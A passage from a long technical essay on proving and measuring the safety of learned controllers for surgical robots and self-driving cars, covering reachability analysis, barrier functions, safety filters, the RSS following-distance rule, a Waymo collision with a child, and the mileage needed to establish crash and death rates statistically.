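Here x is the state of the machine and its surroundings, u is the command that the policy computes from x, and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or slack in a cable. The engineers also specify a set of possible starting states, a bound on w, and an unsafe set of states that the machine must never enter. They must then show that the machine cannot reach the unsafe set from any of the starting states, under any sequence of disturbances within the bound.

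An invented example shows how this can go wrong. The tip of a surgical instrument starts between 9 and 11 millimetres from a plane that it must not cross. At each step the controller moves the tip a fifth of the way to its target, and disturbances shift it by up to 0.1 millimetres either way. If the target lies on the plane, the tip's distance d from the plane follows dₜ₊₁ = 0.8dₜ + w, where w is the disturbance. After one step, d lies between 7.1 and 8.9 millimetres, and after two steps between 5.58 and 7.22. The range first includes points beyond the plane at step 14, so the controller isn't safe.

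Each disturbance has little effect on its own, but a run of them in the same direction can add up to 0.1 + 0.08 + 0.064 + … = 0.5 millimetres. If the designer moves the target to 1 millimetre short of the plane, the tip never comes within 0.5 millimetres of it, however long the controller runs.

### Reachable sets, barriers and network bounds

An engineer can do this kind of calculation by hand if the system has two or three state variables and a simple controller. Larger systems need software, which mostly relies on the methods below.

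| Method | What it takes in | What it returns | How it scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | The model, the policy, the starting states, the bound on disturbances, a number of steps | A set containing every state the system could be in at each step | On a grid, the cost multiplies with each state variable; simple shapes cost far less but become looser |
| Barrier function | The model, the policy, the unsafe set, the bound on disturbances, a candidate function | A proof with no time limit, or a state where the candidate fails | Quick for linear models; hard for nonlinear models with many variables |
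| Neural-network bounds | The network's weights, a set of inputs | Upper and lower limits on the network's output | Rough limits are cheap; exact ones can double in cost with each neuron |

The step-by-step ranges in the example are a simple case of reachability analysis. In a realistic system, the true set of reachable states soon becomes too complicated to store, so the software encloses it in a box or another simple shape. The shape must contain every reachable state, so it is usually larger than the true set, and the excess can grow at every step. If the shape never overlaps the unsafe set, the system is safe up to the last step computed. If they do overlap, the analysis is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that the machine can't reach.

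Dividing the state space into a fine grid gives more precise answers but quickly becomes impractical. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) worked with a pole balanced on a moving cart, which has four state variables, and a four-rotor drone, which has 12. At 50 grid points per variable, the grid would need 6.25 million points for the pole and about 2.4 × 10²⁰ for the drone.

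A barrier function avoids following the system through time. It is a function h of the state that is negative throughout the unsafe set and zero or more at every start. From any state where h is zero or more, and under every permitted disturbance, it must satisfy

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(xₜ)

for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. The value of h can then shrink by at most the fraction γ per step, so it never becomes negative and the system never enters the unsafe set. (In continuous time, the usual condition is that h falls no faster than a constant multiple of its own value.) For the instrument with its target 1 millimetre short of the plane, h = d − 0.5 works with γ = 0.2. The smallest possible next distance is 0.8d + 0.1, which makes the next h at least 0.8d − 0.4, exactly 0.8 times the present one.

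Finding h is the hard part. For a linear model, a standard optimisation program can find one quickly. With a neural network in the loop, no known method always works, and a failed search doesn't show that the system is unsafe. Some researchers train a second network to serve as h, but they must then prove that this network meets the condition at every state.

Reachability analysis and barrier functions both depend on knowing which commands the policy might issue. Network bounds provide this by passing upper and lower limits through the network layer by layer. These limits are often loose. Suppose two neurons always output the same number, between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but limits computed separately for each neuron allow anything from −1 to 1. Exact methods avoid this by splitting the problem into cases. A common type of neuron outputs either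 its input or zero, so every neuron that could do either doubles the number of cases. With 300 such neurons there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Good software can discard most of them early, but many questions about large networks still take too long to answer exactly.

### A safety filter around the policy

A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the learned policy out of the proof and placing a separate safety filter between the policy and the motors. The filter uses a model of the setting to check each command, and replaces any command that could break a safety limit with a similar one that can't.

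In the instrument example, suppose a learned policy now chooses how far to advance at each step. If it outputs s millimetres, the next distance to the plane is d − s + w. With h = d and γ = 0.2, the barrier condition holds as long as s is at most 0.2d − 0.1. At 3 millimetres from the plane, the limit is 0.5 millimetres, so the filter reduces a commanded advance of 2 millimetres to 0.5. At half a millimetre from the plane, the filter allows no advance. The proof works for any policy, even an untrained one, because it doesn't depend on the network's weights.

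The idea predates its use with neural networks. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind a safety rule for cars, cites work on the simplex architecture, in which a simple controller that engineers have checked takes over from a more complex one when necessary.

The filter still needs the value of d. If the measurement can be wrong by up to 1 millimetre, the filter has to subtract 1 millimetre from every reading, so it stops the advance at a reading of 1.5 millimetres instead of 0.5. If the error is really 2 millimetres, the tip can be half a millimetre past the plane while the reading is still 1.5. The filter also needs a correct model of how the machine responds. The robot arms in the rabbit operations took 85 milliseconds to react to a command, so a filter that ignored the delay would check a position the instrument had already left.

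Even with perfect sensing, a filter prevents only the harms that someone has specified. If a policy keeps pushing towards the plane, the filter will hold it there and the operation won't progress. Getting stuck like this over an empty field means only a failed flight for a drone, but getting stuck with a patient's vessel half-divided could do more harm than some of the movements the filter blocked.

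### A following distance that guarantees no collision

The car maker's supplier Mobileye developed a well-known rule of this kind. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and proposed it as a mathematical standard for what every self-driving car must satisfy. One part of it is the smallest safe gap behind another car travelling in the same direction:

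d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

In this formula, v is the speed of the following car and u the speed of the car ahead. The following car takes a reaction time ρ before it brakes, and during that time it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car ahead brakes at a rate of at most B. The first three terms are the furthest the following car can travel before it stops, and the last is the shortest distance in which the car ahead can stop. (If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.)

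For example, two cars are travelling on a freeway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or about 67 mph). The illustrative values are a reaction time of half a second, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During the reaction time, the following car covers 15 metres at its original speed, plus 0.25 metres because it may be accelerating. It is then travelling at 31 metres per second and needs another 96.1 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 56.25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25 = 55.1 metres.

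Now suppose that the following car keeps this gap, but the car ahead stops faster than the formula allows for.

| What the car ahead does | Gap needed | Speed of impact from a gap of 55.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 8 m/s², as assumed | 55.1 m | No impact |
| Brakes at 10 m/s² | 66.4 m | 38 km/h |
| Hits a stationary lorry and stops dead | 111.4 m | 85 km/h |

In every row, the following car's sensors work, it reacts in time, and it brakes as hard as the model requires. It crashes in the lower two rows because B was too low. A collision isn't inevitable when the guarantee fails, though, because the formula assumes worst-case behaviour from the following car. If that car braked at 8 m/s² instead of the required minimum of 5, it would stop about 25 metres short of a car ahead that braked at 10.

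An engineer could assume that the car ahead can stop instantly at any moment and have the controlled car stay 111 metres behind it. With cars 5 metres long, one lane would then carry about 930 cars an hour instead of about 1,800, and other drivers would probably fill the gaps anyway. *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to systems that assist human drivers, explicitly aims to avoid driving so defensive that it blocks traffic. Engineers therefore can't derive B from mathematics alone, because choosing it also means deciding how much risk to accept in exchange for a usable road.

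A mathematical proof can show that the formula follows from its assumptions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining discrete decisions with continuous motion, to prove that cars obeying the rule don't collide lengthwise. It also translated the model into Python code by steps that preserve this guarantee. Monitors derived from the model then checked simulated driving against it and reported disagreements. These methods remove mistakes in algebra and programming, which are common enough to justify the effort, but the value of B has to be established separately.

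The guarantee also depends on other people, since according to *Vision Zero* it holds when everyone on the road complies with RSS. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) agrees with Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that no car can ensure absolute safety in traffic by its own behaviour alone. RSS offers a weaker guarantee, that the car will never cause an accident. Some reachability methods for cars similarly leave out any movement by another road user that would make that person entirely to blame for a crash. Leaving out such movements seems reasonable when the other road user is a drunk driver on the other side of the road, but it is harder to accept when that person is a nine-year-old child.

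### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 in the morning on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a child outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, is the fullest account. It reports that five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round the front of it, and crossed quickly behind a large sport utility vehicle. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked, hit her near its right headlight, and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

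Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's own peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB confirms the initial speed and the braking, but its preliminary account does not give the impact speed.

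If Waymo's figures are right, the car needed less than half a metre more to stop in time, at a braking rate of 8 m/s². With constant braking, the distance in which a car slows from 17 to 6 mph is also enough to stop it from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. A car approaching at 15 mph would therefore have stopped short of the point of impact, assuming the child had come into view at the same distance. The speed limit at the site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

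This arithmetic is rough because the numbers are rounded, and at a different speed the car and the child would have collided differently or not at all. Still, it shows a weakness in Waymo's comparison. A human driver "in the same situation" presumably also starts at 17 mph, so the comparison covers only reactions once the child was visible, not whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly past a line of stopped cars outside a school.

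Slowing down reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. To rule out a collision by braking alone, a car must be able to stop within the distance at which a person might appear. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car can travel at no more than about 16.7 mph if nobody ever appears closer than 5 metres ahead, 9.6 mph for 2 metres and 6.1 mph for 1 metre. But a child can step out half a metre in front of the bumper. If the controller assumes nothing about people, the reachable set of a hidden child covers the lane next to every parked car, so the car is provably safe there only when it is stopped.

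Any useful safety proof for a car on a street has to make assumptions about people, such as how fast they can run or how often they cross between vehicles. A designer can vary these assumptions by place and time, for example to allow for children running into the road near a school in the morning. Someone has to choose the numbers, and the proof remains formally correct even if they are badly chosen.

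The federal investigations are partly about this choice. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January, notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency is examining whether the car showed appropriate caution, how it is meant to behave around schools at drop-off times, and what it did after the impact. The agency asked Waymo, among other things, how it maps school zones and how its cars detect groups of children, according to Waymo's written reply.

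When NTSB published its preliminary account on 3 March, it was still investigating all aspects of the crash and had not determined a probable cause. On 9 November, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentioned the NHTSA investigation but reported no outcome, so that investigation appears to have still been open.

### Limits on geometry and limits on damage

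Surgery allows a stronger kind of proof as long as the limit concerns the instrument and not the tissue, because the proof then depends little on the patient's anatomy. The position of an instrument's tip can be calculated from the angles of the robot's joints and the lengths of its parts. If the tip is 200 millimetres from the pivot and the measured angle can be wrong by 0.2 degrees, the position can be wrong by about 0.7 millimetres. If the shaft can also bend by up to 0.8 millimetres, the total error is at most 1.5 millimetres. A filter that adds this margin around a forbidden region can keep the tip out of it whatever the policy commands.

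The shaft bends when tissue pushes against it, so the 0.8-millimetre figure already assumes a limit on force. A filter could similarly enforce the 10-millimetre limit at the entry point in Yee and colleagues' simulator geometrically, with some allowance for the abdominal wall moving as the animal breathes. That would eliminate violations in the model, but it wouldn't teach the policy to finish the operation from the positions where the filter held it.

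Surgeons care more about tissue damage than about the instrument's coordinates, and predicting damage requires a model of the tissue. The simplest model treats tissue as a spring, so the force equals its stiffness k times the depth δ to which the instrument presses it. In a hypothetical case, the surgeon wants to keep the force below 1 newton and the model sets k at 0.2 newtons per millimetre, so the filter lets the instrument press in by up to 5 millimetres. If inflammation or scarring has raised k to 0.5 in this patient, the same depth produces 2.5 newtons. The tissue may then tear even though the filter correctly enforced the limit derived from the model.

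A force sensor at the tip would let the filter limit the measured force instead of predicting it from depth. But the force at which tissue tears also varies with disease and with the direction and duration of the pull. Heat from a cutting current is even harder to predict, because blood flowing through nearby vessels, which the camera may not show, carries some of it away.

The geometric limit is still useful, particularly near bone, because the forbidden region there stays where the scan showed it. In soft tissue, a surgical team could prove that the tip stays at least 3 millimetres from the mapped position of an artery. If breathing moves the artery by 5 millimetres, the proof still holds for the mapped position but no longer guarantees that the tip avoids the artery. To protect the artery, the team would have to track it during the operation or enlarge the forbidden region by 5 millimetres,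 but the larger region might include the surgical target.

### Certifying a region by sampling

When no proof covers a large enough set of states, engineers can settle for a statistical claim about a larger set. Curcio and colleagues do this for their cart and drone. They start with a simplified linear model and calculate an ellipsoid of states from which a simple controller provably keeps the system stable within its limits. The proof holds only for the linear model, which leaves out nonlinear effects and disturbances.

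Next they train a neural network in a fuller simulator and test it on random starting states from the region. If a run breaks a limit on position, angle or speed, or misses a required level of performance, they add it to the training set and repeat the process. Once the network passes, they extend the region along one axis and start again, until they can't extend it further. They can then state with 99% confidence that at most 1% of random runs from the final region would fail. A little under 460 consecutive runs without a failure are enough to support this.

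The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified ones for the cart and 224.04 times as large for the drone. If both ratios refer to volume, as the method's stated goal implies, each region became on average about 57% longer along every axis, because the cart's region has four dimensions and the drone's has 12. Policies trained with four versions of ordinary reinforcement learning did much worse even in the original regions, breaking the limits in 2.55% to 13.66% of runs with the cart and 5.26% to 47.62% with the drone. Some of that difference probably comes from the retraining on failed runs, which the other methods lacked.

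In real flight tests in a 4-by-4-metre cage, with a powerful fan blowing at the drone, the controller with the mathematical certificate failed. A neural network trained with random errors in its measurements and commands followed its course most smoothly. The certified controller's proof was presumably correct, but the real drone in the wind no longer matched the linear model. Curcio and colleagues blame this mismatch, combined with the fan, for the failure.

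Statistical certificates don't automatically carry over either. Two versions of the drone's network passed verification in the original simulator after the first stage of training, when the verified region was still small, but neither could complete the course in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for moving to real hardware. But the later networks had also trained for longer, and the course may have taken the drone outside the small region its certificate covered.

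The statement itself also has weaknesses. The random starts are spread evenly over the region, whereas real use may favour one corner. If that corner makes up less than 1% of the region, the policy could fail every time there and still satisfy the certificate. The confidence level also needs to allow for repeated attempts, because a policy that fails in exactly 1% of runs has about a 1% chance of passing by luck, and over 20 independent attempts with such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%. A 1% failure rate is also high for a patient. If an operation consisted of 50 separate movements, each with an independent 1% risk, about 39% of operations would include a failure.

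### Errors in perception

All these methods are easier to apply when the state is known. A car doesn't measure the speed of the vehicle ahead perfectly, so a careful designer adds a bound on the error. In the freeway example, if the car ahead might be travelling at 29 metres per second when the sensors indicate 30, it could stop in 52.6 metres instead of 56.25. The following car therefore needs another 3.7 metres of gap, plus an allowance for any error in measuring the gap. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* cites extensions of the rule, including PURSS, which is meant to account for uncertain perception.

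When the perception system is a neural network, the bound on its error has to come from data. Engineers can use conformal calibration, as they do to set the threshold of a runtime monitor. If they take the largest error from 99 independent scenes as the bound, the error in another scene of the same kind exceeds it with a probability of at most 1%. At ten estimates a second, 1% would amount to about six errors above the bound every minute. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so all six might fall within one second, which is worse for a car about to brake than six isolated frames.

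Training with artificial errors has a similar limitation. Curcio and colleagues added fresh random noise of about 5% to every measurement at every step. Such noise largely averages out over a second or two, but blood on an endoscope can push every estimate in the same direction until someone cleans the lens.

An error bound of this sort also applies only to objects the network has detected. If the network misses a pedestrian, the filter has no estimated position to which it can add a margin. A tighter bound on the position of each detected cone might not have helped the Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes without recognising them.

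### Driving from images to steering

These problems come together in end-to-end driving, in which a learned system turns sensor data into steering or a planned path, and engineers train the whole system to drive well. Older designs had separate programs to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a route. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field up to June 2026 and lists runtime safety assurance and planning under uncertainty among its open problems. It classifies evaluation methods as replays of recorded drives, simulation, driving on real roads or judgements by human raters, with no category for formal proof.

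Proofs about networks are limited by computing power, and they also need a precisely defined set of inputs. For the drone, that can be every position within 2 metres of the target and every tilt below some angle. For a camera, an engineer can define the set of all images whose pixels differ by at most 2% from a given photograph, and sometimes prove that the steering hardly changes across that set. But nobody has defined, in terms of pixels, the set of all images in which a child is about to run into the road. No published proof appears to cover collision avoidance for a full end-to-end system in ordinary traffic.

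A safety filter is the obvious substitute. Guan and colleagues note that many influential end-to-end systems keep some internal structure, including maps of occupied space and, in some cases, safety filters. The filter could read the positions of other road users from such a map. But the same network produces the map and the driving plan, so if the plan fails to account for a child, the map is likely to omit the child too. Giving the filter its own radar or laser scanner, with a simpler program to interpret the readings, would make a shared mistake less likely. But it would also restore part of the separate perception system that end-to-end designers set out to replace, and that part would need its own evidence of how often it misses a child.

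## How many trials rare harms require

Engineers have to run a system and count its failures when nobody can model its setting well enough for a proof, as with a car that steers from camera images in ordinary traffic. If a harm is rare, most sets of trials will not include it. The strength of the evidence from trials without failures therefore depends on how many there were, and the worst harms require a very large number.

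### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in every trial and that the trials are independent. The chance that all of n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record becomes less likely as p grows, so it is evidence against large values of p. Statisticians usually reject any value that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

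p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is an upper bound at 95% confidence, which means that a bound calculated this way is too low at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of lying below the bound, because that chance also depends on what one had reason to believe before the trials.

In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that their learned system had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders, outside the body, without a failure. With eight trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 31%, because a system that failed in almost one operation in three would still have a 5% chance of eight successes in a row. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence level takes 2,995 operations without a failure. One failure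 raises the number to about 4,740, and two raise it to about 6,300.

A surgeon removing a gallbladder can injure the main bile duct by mistaking it for the duct of the gallbladder. Flum, Cheadle and colleagues (2003), in *Bile Duct Injury During Cholecystectomy and Survival in Medicare Beneficiaries*, found this injury in 0.5% of about 1.57 million operations on American patients, most of them elderly. A robot would need 598 operations without such an injury to show that its rate is no higher. Showing that its rate is lower would take many more. If the robot halved the rate, a trial comparing it with surgeons would need about 7,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

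These numbers depend on independent trials, an unchanged system and conditions that match future use. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, who says the corresponding argument for cars assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Surgical experiments can break these assumptions. A team that retrains its policy after the fifth of eight operations has only three trials of the new policy, and three successes leave a bound of 63%. Steps on the same organ aren't independent either, because one awkward piece of anatomy can make several of them fail. A hundred successful steps in one pig are therefore weaker evidence than one successful step in each of a hundred pigs. Bench trials on gallbladders, however many there are, can't support a bound for living patients, because the patients bleed and the bench specimens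 don't.

### Miles without a death

On roads, trials are usually counted in miles. A fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without causing a death to show that it causes no more than one death per 100 million miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at RAND, an American research institute, made the first well-known calculation of this kind for driverless cars. It used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death as evidence that it matches that rate. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

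That is the cheapest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If deaths do occur and the aim is to show that the fleet is better than human drivers, the number of miles is roughly

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

where H is the human death rate per mile and λ is the fleet's true rate. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet better to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the difference H − λ is squared in the denominator, small improvements are extremely expensive to demonstrate. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths needs 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the 100 cars. At 5% fewer, the figure is 215 billion miles.

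Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't establish the safety of such cars before the public uses them. They treated H as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Over a test lasting decades, the benchmark for the fleet would change.

Verifying injury rates takes far fewer miles than verifying death rates. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles are enough to show that a system matches them, and 161 million miles can show a 20% improvement. Kalra and Paddock's small test fleet would have needed years to drive 161 million miles, but Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in about ten months.

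### Software that must almost never fail

In the early 1990s, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made an older version of this argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail about once every ten billion hours on average, so testers would expect to wait more than a million years for one failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

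Engineers normally repair each bug they find and test again, but predicting the final version's reliability from the rate of improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They calculated that reaching the required reliability would mean removing 23 bugs, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure. Even this estimate assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data.

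The standard for cars is much lower. At 25 mph, one death per 100 million miles is one per four million hours of driving, which is 2,500 times as frequent as the failures in Butler and Finelli's example. This is why a large commercial fleet can hope to measure a death rate at all. Butler and Finelli noted that testers can avoid the problem for slow systems if they can run them much faster than real time, which is one attraction of simulation.

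### What Waymo's miles can resolve

Waymo has published by far the largest record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by the company's own researchers, covers 56.7 million rider-only miles up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that operators must file with the federal government, and the mileage from the company. For the human benchmark, they divided police-reported crashes by estimated miles driven, for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. They sorted crashes into 11 types.

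Compared with the benchmark, the cars had significantly fewer crashes of three kinds: those with any reported injury, those with airbag deployment and those with suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, as were single-vehicle and secondary crashes. No crash type was significantly more frequent, but there was too little data on the rarer types to reliably detect a moderate increase.

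Waymo's newest release uses the same methods and extends the record to 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The table shows Waymo's injury crashes by type, next to the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
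| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

All these differences are statistically significant. For airbag deployments, the differences in head-on collisions (9 against 13 expected) and secondary crashes (19 against 30) are not yet significant.

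The published figures imply that Waymo's cars had three crashes causing serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. If the human benchmark is exact, random variation in a count of three means the reduction could be between 85% and 99%. The evidence for a single city can be much weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the 8.6 million miles there. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

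Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and acknowledges that it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, one would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would be borderline under the zero-failure bound. If the fleet has 80% fewer deaths, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show a lower death rate, since a record of two deaths or fewer would then be both likely and significant. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027. However, the correct benchmark for city streets may differ from the national one, and this calculation treats every mile since the service began as evidence about the same system.

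### An outside count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made a separate comparison in a preprint, *Rise of the machines*. Federal reports on driverless cars include very minor contact, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The three researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. At least two of them had to agree on each case.

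The initial 1,692 records covered 977 separate incidents, of which 736 were crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. Only 22% of these crashes were, or may have been, serious enough to count. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 64 of the counted crashes involved Waymo vehicles without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate is 68% lower, though chance variation in the 64 crashes alone would allow a reduction of about 60% to 76%.

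The federal data contained no fatal crashes during the study period (July 2021 to December 2024). By the zero-failure bound, zero deaths in 50 million miles is compatible with a rate of up to six deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the national rate.

The two analyses disagree most about San Francisco, where IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the lower figure may reflect inconsistent judgments about which crashes people would report to the police. Another likely reason is that Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of a city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used rates for the whole urban area. Human drivers crash more often in dense districts, so the area-wide rates probably make them look safer than they are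 on the streets where Waymo drives.

IIHS made its own judgements, but it relied on mileage supplied by Waymo and crash reports written by operators. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), another preprint, found signs that the wording of such reports matters. Jang had a language model extract facts from the written accounts and compared them with the coded fields on the same forms. The coded point of contact showed the automated vehicle striking something in 26 crashes, but the model reached the same conclusion from the text in only seven of them. Human readers may do better, but they start from the same accounts. Even if the accounts had led IIHS to miss a quarter of the crashes that belonged in its count, Waymo's rate would still be about 58% below the human one.

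### Objections to the benchmark

A benchmark built from all human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA calls this bar far too low. Waymo answers that comparing its cars with all drivers shows how the cars change safety on today's roads. It also says that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

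Kalra and Paddock cite alcohol as a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk people drive only a small share of all miles, the death rate without them is roughly 0.64 per 100 million miles, and the required death-free distance rises from 275 million to about 466 million miles. The injury result looks less sensitive to this adjustment, because removing half of all human injury crashes from the benchmark would still leave Waymo's rate about 64% lower.

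Newer cars also protect people better than older ones, whoever is driving. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, then under peer review, that compared its service with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 90% lower than for those cars and 92% lower than for human-driven cars of all ages, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

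Empty cars are a more serious complication, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure. Jang found no passengers in 52% of driverless crashes. Among crashes severe enough to compare with police data, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving automated cars and in 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only automated cars with people inside, the 28% rose to 44%. Empty vehicles therefore account for about 42% of the gap in severity. That gap is in how bad crashes are once they happen, so it doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is spurious. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, so they provide a check, and crashes with an airbag deployment were also 82% less frequent than the benchmark.

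Waymo also scales up the human rate in the injury benchmark, because an estimated 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Mistakenly dividing human crashes, rather than crashed vehicles, by miles has the opposite effect and understates the human rate. An average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so a robotaxi fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would appear to crash almost twice as often. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 190 crashes per 100 million miles seems to have this flaw when applied to a single fleet.

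None of these corrections is large enough to reverse the result for injuries on city streets. Jang's analysis, which doesn't require mileage data, also supports this result. In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, automated cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one by definition, apart from chains of more than two cars. Automated cars braking in ways that surprise the driver behind could explain part of the difference, but Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars.

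Crash statistics also leave out some harms. The comparison covers only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so it misses a collision between two other vehicles that swerve to avoid the Waymo. Police data usually leave out vehicles that weren't touched too, so the comparison is still fair. Driving into a closed lane among road workers isn't counted if nobody is hit. Injury figures also exclude animals. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes a car that hit a small dog in San Francisco and the local protests over such incidents, after which a city supervisor asked that residents vote on whether the cars may operate.

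The benchmark also covers surface streets only, because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The favourable statistics therefore don't cover freeways, where the regulators' ban applies. The cities in the comparison get no appreciable snow, so adding miles there provides no trials of driving in snow.

### New software and old miles

Waymo changes its software regularly, but its comparison pools nearly every rider-only mile since the service began. Waymo argues that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the record by version would leave too little data for each one. It uses separate tests to decide whether a new release is safe enough to use.

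Both points are reasonable, but the second shows how much the pooling matters. At four million miles a week, a release covers 16 million miles in its first four weeks.

| Harm | Expected from human drivers in 16 million miles | What a month's record can show |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 60 crashes | A large improvement, quite clearly |
| Serious injury or death | About 3.4 crashes | An improvement only if there are none |
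| Death | About 0.17 deaths | Almost nothing |

With no deaths in that month, the upper bound would be about 19 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly 17 times the human rate. A stronger claim requires assuming that the new version resembles the old ones in whatever matters for fatal crashes. This is often plausible because most updates change little. It is least plausible for a large update, such as a new driving network, which is also when the evidence is most needed.

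One can partly check the assumption by subtracting one release of the data from the next. Waymo (2026) reported 707 fewer injury crashes than expected over about 220 million miles to the end of March, and the later release reports 841 fewer over 271.3 million. Between April and June, Waymo therefore had roughly 30 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 160 over the same distance. This reduction is close to the long-run average, so the software used that spring doesn't appear to have been noticeably worse at avoiding injuries. The same subtraction suggests no serious-injury crashes in the quarter, but that number is less reliable because Waymo doesn't classify a crash as serious until it has the police report.

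Butler and Finelli described another form of the same problem. When engineers fix a bug, the earlier trials become evidence about a different program. They could keep the trials valid by leaving known bugs in the final version, but few people would want Waymo to leave a known defect in its cars for that reason.

### One defect in every car

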